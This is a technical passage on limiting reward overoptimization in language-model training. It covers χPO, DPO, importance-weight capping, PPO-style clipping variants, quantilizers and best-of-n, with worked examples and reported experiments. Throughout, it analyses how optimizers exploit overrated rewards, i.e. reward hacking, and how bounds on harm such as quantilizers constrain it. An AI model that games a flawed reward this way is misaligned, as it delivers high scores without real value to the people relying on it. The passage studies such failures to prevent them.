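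Pessimism means rating each policy at the low end of what the data support. Suppose one response has an average rating of 0.7 from a thousand people and another has a single rating of 0.9. A pessimistic method would choose the first, because the second might be much worse. The chi-squared penalty is pessimistic because it subtracts more from a policy's estimated reward when the error in that estimate could be larger.

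Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's average true reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to

√(C/n)

Here n is the number of labeled pairs and C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. This is a single-policy guarantee, so χPO can compete with a well-covered policy without data on responses that policy would never give. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so it may require data on almost all responses.

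Engineers can also build pessimism into the reward model. According to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a model avoided reward hacking without the KL penalty that policies trained on an ordinary reward model needed.

### A four-action example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference model that chooses among four actions. Two of them are rare, each with a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of pairs of samples in the data. One rare action has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner knows only that one of the two is good. With n = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither appears in the data, so the learner has to guess. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 if it guesses wrong.

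| Action | Reference | True reward | Estimated reward | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Common, bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

The reference model has an average true reward of 0.30. Optimizing with the KL penalty lowers the average to 0.03, while optimizing with the mixed penalty raises it to 0.36. Under KL, both actions that appear in the data lose probability, including the better one, which falls from 50% to 6.3%. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur even if training finds the exact optimum.

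If the learner guesses right, the KL policy earns 0.97 and the mixed policy earns 0.62. Over many fair guesses, they would average 0.50 and 0.49. In this example, the mixed penalty limits the harm from a wrong guess but gives up most of the gain from a right one. This protection is more valuable when the learner could overrate many rare actions, because an optimizer will favor the ones with the largest errors.

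A larger β would also protect the KL policy, but it would limit how much the policy could learn. Huang and colleagues show that the KL policy avoids the error only if β is above about 1/(2 log n), which falls very slowly as data accumulate. With a million pairs, that threshold is still 0.036, whereas χPO can use a β proportional to 1/√n, or around 0.001. In a version of the example with two prompts, they prove that no β lets DPO's shortfall shrink faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n.

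### Why a likelihood term can fail

DPO with a likelihood term also fails on this construction. The two candidate policies, one for each guess, give the common actions identical probabilities and differ only in which rare action they favor. If the data contain only common actions, both candidates have the same DPO loss and the same likelihood term, so no weight on the likelihood term helps the learner choose between them.

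*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* proved a guarantee for the likelihood term, but the proof requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. In the four-action example, that average would give both rare actions a reward of 0.5. The resulting policy would choose the common, decent action 83% of the time, and the likelihood term would strongly favor it. This cautious option isn't available when the learner must choose one of the two extremes. The reward functions that a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set. The counterexample shows that the guarantee can fail for such models, though a likelihood term may still help in practice, as it did in several experiments with DPO.

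### Summarization experiments and later tests

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the win rate of each model's summaries against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
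| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods differ by less than the margin of error, but a poor choice of β or too much training does far less harm with χPO. Its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. Comparisons at equal β also favor χPO somewhat, because it applies a stronger penalty for the same β.

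Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed a competing method in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* and repeated the summarization test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At β = 0.01, χPO prevented overoptimization, but the other earlier remedies they tried, including DPO with a likelihood term, did not. They then compared the methods on general instructions at β = 0.05, with a single epoch of training.

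| Method | Win rate, Anthropic-HH | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |

χPO did worse than DPO on two of the three tests. This may be a sign of excess caution, since overoptimization is mild at this setting and a stronger penalty has less to prevent.

### Assumptions and the cost of caution

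χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. Many preference datasets instead contain responses from other models, some of them proprietary, whose probabilities nobody outside the company can compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* tested χPO on one such dataset, UltraFeedback. χPO beat the starting model in 70.7% of comparisons for a Llama model and 82.8% for a Mistral model. DPO with a likelihood term reached 69.7% and 72.4%, and the paper's own ensemble method 76.1% and 87.2%. The loss of the guarantee didn't stop χPO from working, although the ensemble did better.

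The guarantee also requires realizability, meaning the network can exactly represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. It further assumes that the implicit rewards, β × (z + log z), stay within a fixed range for every response and every policy the network can represent. This second assumption already limits the density ratio of responses that don't appear in the data.

Real networks can violate that limit, and the χPO loss doesn't enforce it. In the earlier DPO example, three trained policies had the same DPO loss of 0.489. Their χPO losses differ, and are lower when the chosen response becomes more likely. The χPO loss is 0.470 if the probabilities of both responses fall, 0.452 if the chosen response's probability is unchanged, and 0.418 if it rises. But the loss doesn't depend on where the lost probability goes. If both responses become less likely and 15% of the probability moves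 to a one-in-a-billion string, the loss is still 0.470. Clipping doesn't help, because it affects only the responses in the training pairs.

The guarantee also depends on the form of the preferences. The error bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,026 for R = 5. Such factors come from the Bradley–Terry model, because when one response almost always beats another, comparisons give little information about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the original guarantee to corrupted labels and to labels flipped at random for privacy. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error, which limits how much any single wrong label can contribute.

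The right β depends on how well the data cover the policy χPO is compared with. This coverage is usually unknown, and when it is, the error bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C. For C = 100, the same guarantee then requires 100 times as much data.

Too large a β can prevent useful learning even when the reward is accurate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses solves a problem, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty solves the problem 96% of the time, while the best policy under the mixed penalty solves it 0.9% of the time. Reaching 99% with the mixed penalty takes a β of about 0.001.

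Long responses make this tradeoff harder because chi-squared divergence compounds over tokens. Suppose a policy changes each token's distribution independently, by a chi-squared divergence of 0.02. Over 500 tokens, the KL divergence adds up to only about 5, but the average density ratio for responses sampled from the policy is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000.

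## Importance weights and the limits placed on them

Importance weighting uses an old policy's records to estimate how well a new policy would do, weighting each recorded reward by the density ratio new(x)/old(x). A few very large weights can dominate the estimate, so engineers cap, rescale or clip them. These limits control noise and slow down change, but they don't keep a policy's outputs plausible.

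### Estimating one policy from another's records

For a log of n actions and their rewards, the estimated average reward of a new policy is

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x) × reward(x), where w(x) = new(x)/old(x)

The old policy takes action x with probability old(x), which cancels the denominator of the weight. The estimate is therefore unbiased (correct on average over many logs) if the old policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take.

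A single log can still give a badly misleading estimate. Suppose an action with a probability of 0.0002 under the old policy appears once in a log of 1,000 actions and earned the maximum reward of 1. For a new policy that always takes this action, its weight is 1/0.0002, or 5,000, and every other logged action has a weight of 0. The estimated average reward is 5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5, although no policy can average more than 1.

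If the action always earns 1, the estimate is 0 in the 82% of logs where the action never appears, 5 in 16%, and 10 or more in the remaining 2%. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 2.2. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 500,000 logged actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most C/n, where C is the average density ratio over the new policy's own actions, which is 5,000 here. The theory of χPO uses the same C to measure coverage.

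### Choosing a policy for its estimate

For a policy fixed in advance, high variance can make the estimate either too low or too high. If an algorithm instead picks the policy with the highest estimate, it favors policies whose estimates are too high.

Suppose the old policy takes one common action 80% of the time, with an average reward of 0.6. It divides the other 20% equally among 1,000 rare actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A log of 1,000 actions then contains about 200 rare ones, about 20 of which earned 1. A policy that always takes one of these lucky actions has an estimated average reward of at least 5, while the estimate for the common action is close to 0.6. The algorithm therefore chooses a policy with a true average reward of 0.1.

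The estimate of 5 is 50 times too high for two reasons. The action earned 1 instead of its average of 0.1, which accounts for a factor of 10. It also appeared once when it was expected to appear 0.2 times, which accounts for a factor of 5. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call the second kind of error "propensity overfitting", where "propensity" means the old policy's probability of an action.

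Propensity overfitting can occur even without lucky rewards. In an example adapted from Swaminathan and Joachims, there are k inputs and k outputs, and the old policy picks outputs uniformly at random. The correct output earns 2 and any other earns 1, so the best possible average is 2. If every input in the log is different, a policy that repeats the logged output for each input has a weight of k on every record. Its estimated average reward is then at least k, even if every logged output was wrong. With 100 outputs, the estimate is at least 100.

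Subtracting 2 from every reward should not change which policy is best. But the correct output now earns 0 and the others −1, so a policy that avoids every logged output has weights of 0 and an estimate of 0, the same as a perfect policy. The optimizer can raise the estimate by putting more probability on the logged outputs when rewards are positive and by avoiding them when rewards are negative.

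### Capping and self-normalizing

The capped estimate replaces each weight w with min(w, M). With M = 100, the estimate for the rare action in the first example falls from 5 to 100/1,000, or 0.1. The self-normalized estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimate = Σ w(x) × reward(x) / Σ w(x)

For the same action it is 5,000/5,000, or 1.0.

Capping introduces a large bias. If the rare action always earns 1, the capped estimate averages only 0.02 over many logs. With positive rewards, capping can only lower an estimate, which makes it a form of pessimism. With negative rewards, it understates losses. A reward of −1 with a weight of 5,000 contributes −0.1 instead of −5. Capping also doesn't keep estimates within the range of possible rewards. In the example with 100 outputs, every weight is 100, so a cap of 100 changes nothing.

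The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of recorded rewards, so it can't leave their range. Adding a constant to every reward raises the estimate by the same constant. Its bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. But an estimate of 1.0 for the rare action depends on a single observation, and self-normalizing removes the error from propensity overfitting but not the error from lucky rewards. In the example with 1,000 rare actions, most of the 20 lucky ones have a self-normalized estimate of 1.0 and beat the common action at 0.6. Capping the weights at 100 produces a more biased estimate, but it gives nearly all of the lucky actions an estimate of 0.1, so the algorithm correctly chooses the common action.

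The opposite happened in an experiment by Swaminathan and Joachims, who turned labeled datasets into logs and trained policies on them. One dataset had 22 possible labels per item, and the old policy got an average of 3.44 of them wrong. The researchers' earlier method caps the weights and adds a penalty for variance, and their later one also self-normalizes. The average weight in the log should be close to 1.

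| Method | Rewards | Average weight | Wrong labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | All positive | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| Capped | All negative | 0.00 | 17.31 |
| Capped and self-normalized | All positive | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| Capped and self-normalized | All negative | 0.94 | 2.08 |

With negative rewards, the capped method learned to avoid the logged outputs and did worse than random guessing, which would get 11 labels wrong. Self-normalizing prevented this, but without the variance penalty the self-normalized method still got 3.61 labels wrong, slightly more than the old policy.

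An optimizer can also exploit self-normalization. Suppose a new policy takes a well-recorded action with a reward of 1 only 0.1% of the time, and otherwise does something the old policy never did. The plain estimate is about 0.001, but the self-normalized estimate is 1.0, because it covers only the part of the policy that overlaps with the log. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes this failure in a recommendation system. Moving the policy to or past the edge of the logged data reduces the sum of the weights, which raises the estimate.

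Another correction subtracts a baseline b from every reward and adds it back at the end:

estimate = b + (1/n) Σ w(x) × [reward(x) − b]

This is unbiased for any b chosen without looking at the log. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that in large logs, self-normalizing is nearly equivalent to setting b to the new policy's true average reward. The best b is the covariance of w and w × reward, divided by the variance of w, and with enough data it does at least as well as self-normalizing. Estimating b from the same log introduces a small bias, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

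This result is about evaluating a fixed policy. For a policy that avoids everything in the log, all the weights are 0 and the estimate is b. If b is higher than the estimates for policies that the log covers well, the optimizer will again select a policy that avoids the data.

### Clipping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models uses the same ratio. Training samples a batch of responses from the model and then updates the model several times on that batch. After the first update, the model differs from the copy that generated the responses. The old policy in the ratio is that recent copy, not the fixed reference model used in a KL penalty.

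Each token has an advantage A, which measures how much better than expected the result was. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used variant of PPO, samples several responses to each prompt. It computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

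min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function moves any value outside the interval to the nearer end, and ε is typically 0.2. If A is positive, the objective rises with r up to 1.2 and is then flat. If A is negative, it rises as r falls to 0.8 and is then flat. If a bad token has become more probable, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still push its probability back down.

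Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither.

Like a cap on weights, clipping removes the incentive to push r past the limit but doesn't keep r within it. One large update can carry r past the limit, and because all tokens share the same network, updates for other tokens can also change a clipped token's probability.

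### Stopping the gradient or shrinking it

Other methods limit the weight in the gradient instead of the objective. Write ∇ log new(x) for the direction that raises the log-probability of an output. Truncated importance sampling uses the update

min(r, 1) × A × ∇ log new(x)

CISPO, a 2025 method for language models, uses

clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A × ∇ log new(x)

and treats the clipped ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. The tapered method of Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, uses A × ∇ log new(x) for good outputs and min(r, 1) × A × ∇ log new(x) for bad ones.

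The table shows the number that multiplies A × ∇ log new(x) when an output has become ten times less or ten times more probable. PPO uses ε = 0.2, the cap is 5, and CISPO clips to the range from 0 to 5.

| Method | Good output, r = 0.1 | Good output, r = 10 | Bad output, r = 0.1 | Bad output, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Capped estimate | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
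| PPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| CISPO | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Tapered | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The capped estimate and PPO stop the gradient, while the other three limits only shrink it. Under CISPO, a good token that is already ten times more probable than before still gets a gradient five times the normal size. CISPO therefore limits each token's contribution to an update, but not how far the policy can move.

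Stopping the gradient wastes data if the responses are old. Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems, then trained it on all of them in one pass with no KL penalty. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data had left its clipping range. The tapered method did best, followed by DPO.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, improved at first and then collapsed. It used no ratio, so the push against a bad response never weakened, however improbable the response became. In the tapered method, a bad response that has become a thousand times less probable gets only a thousandth of the push. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, when some rewards are negative, the objective has an upper limit only if the weight on bad responses can fall to zero. The tapered method keeps a weight of 1 on good responses, so the policy can recover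 one whose probability has dropped.

Importance sampling with no limit on the weights did as well as the tapered method at first, but only because the training program also capped the overall size of each update. When Le Roux and colleagues raised that cap from 1 to 100 and made 60% of the examples negative, the tapered method still improved the model, but unlimited weights made it worse. By the end of training with unlimited weights, 31% of the model's solutions had bad reasoning, compared with 12% for the starting model.

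### Why a ratio limit is not a plausibility constraint

PPO limits how much a token's probability can change relative to its old value, however high or low that value is. If the limit on the ratio is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.000001 reaches it at 0.0000012, and a token at 0.8 reaches it at 0.96. A token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach it. A plausibility threshold depends instead on how high the probability is. With α = 0.1, it excludes the one-in-a-million token whatever its ratio, and it puts no limit on the ratio of a token at 0.8.

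PPO's limit also resets with every batch, because the latest model becomes the old policy for the next batch. A token whose probability grows by 20% per batch can go from one in a million to near certainty in 76 batches. Growth would be slow at first because training raises a token's probability directly only when the token appears in a batch, but the ratio limit doesn't prevent the growth.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this uneven limit as a flaw in PPO because it over-penalizes low-probability tokens and under-penalizes high-probability ones. It limits the divergence between the two policies directly. To save memory, it approximates the divergence by comparing only two outcomes, such as the sampled token and all other tokens combined. *BandPO* (2026) converts a divergence limit into a clipping range that depends on the token's probability. *TROLL*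 (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that moves the updated policy back within a set distance of the old one.

Such limits can be much looser for rare tokens. Suppose KL(old‖new) may not exceed 0.01, counting only whether the model picks a given token or any other. A token with a probability of 80% can then rise only to about 85%, but a one-in-a-million token can rise to about 1%, a ten-thousandfold increase. This makes useful rare tokens easier to learn, but the limit would allow the same increase for "NetMessage".

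### From tokens to whole responses

Because token ratios multiply, limiting each token's ratio does little to limit the ratio of the whole response. If every token's ratio is 1.2, the ratio of a 100-token response is about 83 million. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) notes that responses often exceed 10,000 tokens.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) clips a single ratio for each response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Lei and colleagues set the limit at 1.002. In a 10,000-token response, the product of the token ratios can still reach 1.002¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 480 million.

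The correct weight for a token lies between these two. It is the prefix ratio, the product of the token ratios from the start of the response through that token. The earlier ratios correct for how often the new policy would reach this point, and the last one corrects for how often it would choose this token there. The weight doesn't need the ratios of later tokens, because a correctly defined advantage already averages over what might follow. Suppose the new policy would write the first 50 tokens only a thousandth as often as the old one did, and the next token's own ratio is 1. That token should have about a thousandth of the usual influence, but PPO gives it full weight.

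The prefix ratio is exact on average but very noisy, so Lei and colleagues replace it with a rough substitute, the token's own ratio multiplied by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. They call this method MinPRO and clip its weights as CISPO does. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems, delaying each batch so that the responses came from an older version of the model. The table gives average scores on seven math tests by the age of the responses, measured in model updates. M2PO is another clipping method designed for old data.

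| Method | 0–15 updates | 32–47 updates | 64–79 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

With nearly fresh data, the choice of limit made little difference. With older data, GRPO and GSPO, which stop the gradient, lost about 10 points, while CISPO lost 2. However, each score comes from the saved version of the model that did best on the same seven tests, so the scores don't reflect later failures. CISPO's training collapsed even with fresh data.

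Lei and colleagues also tested the full prefix product, the theoretically exact weight, on the oldest data in the table. It scored 52.7, below both biased substitutes, MinPRO (58.3) and the geometric mean of the prefix's token ratios (57.3). MinPRO still scored 57.2 with responses 256 to 271 updates old. Its substitute is biased because the smallest earlier ratio can fall but never rise as a response gets longer, which tends to give later tokens less weight.

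### Clipping the prefix ratio

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, use the prefix ratio r to decide when to clip. Their measure of change is

φ(r) = r − 1 − log r

This is 0 when r = 1 and positive otherwise. The average of r over the old policy's samples is 1, so the average of φ(r) is exactly KL(old‖new) for prefixes of that length. Clipping begins when φ(r) exceeds

t × δ / (geometric mean of the old token probabilities)

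where t is the number of tokens so far and δ is 0.002 for increases and 0.0005 for decreases. The table compares the largest prefix ratio that each rule allows if every token so far has the same ratio and an old probability of 0.8. The column for GSPO treats the prefix as a complete response.

| Tokens | Token limit of 1.2 | GSPO limit of 1.002 | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 × 10⁷ | 1.2 | 1.9 |
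| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁷⁹² | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 29 |

EPIC's limit grows roughly in proportion to length, while the other two grow exponentially. Like PPO's limit, it removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range but doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays inside. It also doesn't limit the ratios of single tokens, since a token with a ratio of 100 can follow a prefix with a ratio of 0.01. To avoid very large updates, EPIC weights the gradient by the geometric mean of the prefix's token ratios, so it too departs from the exact correction.

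Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch and averaged scores over three runs on four math tests. EPIC scored 39.34%, GSPO 32.84% and GRPO 28.65%. The strongest competitor, a GRPO variant called DAPO, scored 35.45%. The competing methods used their published default limits, which may not suit this setting.

The instability also came partly from the model being a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Its choice of subnetworks can change between sampling and training. Recording these choices and reusing them in training raised the score of GRPO with a higher upper limit from 33.98% to 36.80%. EPIC scored 38.10% in the same comparison without reusing them.

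Developers have not settled on one approach. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token separately, as GRPO does, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO.

### Removing the correction or the clipping

In PPO and GRPO, the ratio corrects the size of each update and determines when clipping stops the gradient. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed one of these roles at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two updates per batch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

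Setting GRPO's importance weights to 1 while keeping the clipping made almost no difference over 300 steps. Removing the clipping while keeping the weights made training very unstable. A method with neither collapsed after 120 to 180 steps unless it had a strong enough KL penalty.

However, clipping isn't always necessary. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, reached a final reward of 0.74 normally, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute its stability to smaller updates, since dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages.

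The correction mattered little here partly because the responses were at most one update old. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, MinPRO and CISPO used the same clipping range and differed only in the prefix factor. MinPRO led by 0.6 points with nearly fresh data, and by 2.6 and 1.7 points with older data. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect the correction to become more important as the data gets older.

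Ratio clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, because the old and new policies are identical and every ratio is 1. GRPO collapsed within 800 steps in this setting. A weak KL penalty toward the original model (coefficient 0.001) only delayed the collapse to around step 900.

Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse by skipping responses that the current model already finds very probable, those whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above 0.86. They show that changing a token's probability p by a small amount d requires a KL divergence of at least about

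d² / [2p(1 − p)]

The same small change in probability therefore produces about 13 times as much KL divergence at a probability of 0.98 as at 0.5. Skipping the same share of responses at random made training collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit came from which responses the method skipped. The method also skipped bad responses that were very probable, and training collapsed when Zhang and colleagues put them back.

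Additionally skipping responses with a geometric mean probability below 0.6 did not help. The model generates its own training data, so very improbable tokens seldom appear in it. A plausibility threshold would therefore remove little in this setting, and it would keep the highly probable responses that made training unstable.

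## How the constraints compare as pressure rises

A problem with three possible answers shows how each constraint behaves as optimization gets stronger. The reference model usually gives an ordinary answer, sometimes a good one, and very rarely a junk one. The score greatly overrates the junk answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
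| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Junk | 0.0001 | 10 | 0 |

This score has a correlation of 0.94 with true value over samples from the reference model, because junk is too rare in those samples to lower the correlation much.

### Three answers under five constraints

The next table shows how often an exact optimizer would give each answer. The mixed penalty is the sum of chi-squared and KL that χPO uses. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference model's answers, ranked by score. Here the plausibility threshold applies to whole answers, and the program picks the highest-scoring answer that passes.

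| Constraint | Setting | Ordinary | Good | Junk | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.55 |
| KL penalty | β = 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.57 |
| KL penalty | β = 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 0.21 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.00 |
| Mixed penalty | β = 1 | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Mixed penalty | β = 0.05 | 0.0% | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.98 |
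| Mixed penalty | β = 0.01 | 0.0% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Mixed penalty | β = 0.001 | 0.0% | 10.1% | 89.9% | 0.10 |
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 34.9% | 65.0% | 0.1% | 0.82 |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 0.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| Best-of-n | n = 10,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.37 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.001 | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| Threshold | α = 0.0001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.00 |
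| Threshold | α = 0.1 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Threshold | α = 0.2 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 |

The KL penalty doesn't do much better than the reference model at any β. Its best average is 0.57, at a β of about 2.1. The good answer overtakes the ordinary one only when e^(1/β) exceeds 9. Junk scores ten times as high as the good answer, so its multiplier is then more than 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Under the mixed penalty, large ratios grow roughly in proportion to the score, and junk doesn't reach 50% until β falls to about 0.002.

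The threshold works for any α between about 0.00011 and 0.11. Below that range it admits junk, and above it excludes the good answer.

The results for the KL and mixed policies depend on how much the score overrates junk. If junk scored 1.1 instead of 10, the KL policy at β = 0.1 would produce it 0.3% of the time and would have an average true value above 0.99. If junk scored 1,000, the KL policy at β = 2 would produce almost nothing else, and the mixed policy at β = 1 would produce it 9.9% of the time. The results for best-of-n, the quantilizer and the threshold wouldn't change, because these methods use only the order of the scores.

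### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes them. A quantilizer's base distribution could be, for example, a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each one.

A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. It follows that, for any measure of harm that is never negative,

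average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base distribution

If people take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000, even if the score ranks it highest. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this limit on harm.

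Best-of-n has the same limit with n in place of 1/q, but it is less effective within that limit. In the example, best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer both produce junk 0.1% of the time, but best-of-10 also gives the ordinary answer 35% of the time because the good one often isn't among its ten draws. A program could imitate the quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing at random from the best 100, but this takes 100 times as many draws as best-of-10.

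The limit on harm is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. According to *when to use quantilization*, a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but should penalize the mistakes they often make themselves. If people make an unpenalized mistake 5% of the time and it raises the score, a 0.05-quantilizer could make that mistake every time.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results. Repetition is a problem because the limits on individual decisions multiply. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes 20 separate decisions can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely. If the decisions are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each, expected harm still rises by at most a factor of 10. But harm can also come from the combination of decisions, as in a malicious program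 written one character at a time.

### A plausibility threshold for actions

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) used the same relative threshold three years before contrastive decoding, to learn from a fixed log of another player's games. Q-learning trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each action. These estimates can be far off for actions missing from the log, and choosing the highest estimate favors overestimated actions. The network also learns from its own estimates, so errors spread from one situation to others.

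Discrete batch-constrained Q-learning trains a second network to imitate the logged player. It allows an action only if the imitator gives it more than τ times the probability of the most likely action, then picks the allowed action with the highest estimated reward. It applies the same rule when the network learns from its own estimates. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives imitation. The experiments used τ = 0.3.

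An earlier version, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), handles continuous actions such as motor commands. It is a form of best-of-n that samples plausible actions from a model of the data, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the threshold on nine Atari games, using 10 million steps logged from a partly trained player, and the threshold beat every other method on all nine. A method with a KL penalty toward an imitator often started well and then failed as its reward estimates diverged, though better tuning might have helped.

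On most games, however, the threshold method only matched the logged player with its random moves removed. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to real learning from the log. The threshold probably contributed, because in most episodes the player moved at random a fifth of the time, which made each alternative at most about a tenth as likely as the preferred move. An accurate imitator would therefore put every alternative below the 0.3 cutoff.

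### The limits of best-of-n with an imperfect score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how errors in a reward model affect best-of-n. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error on samples from the reference model. Let C be the average density ratio of some better policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and R. Once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most an amount proportional to

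R × C × log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. The second term's √n factor matches the error bound in the theory of χPO, where the average error is at most √C times the typical error and C is the average density ratio. For best-of-n with no tied scores, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

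At the best n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) for a fixed C. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n would improve by a factor of about 100. Best-of-n is limited because n has to be large to find good responses but small to keep the ratio low.

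### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs in a method called inference-time pessimism. It samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty alone, which is

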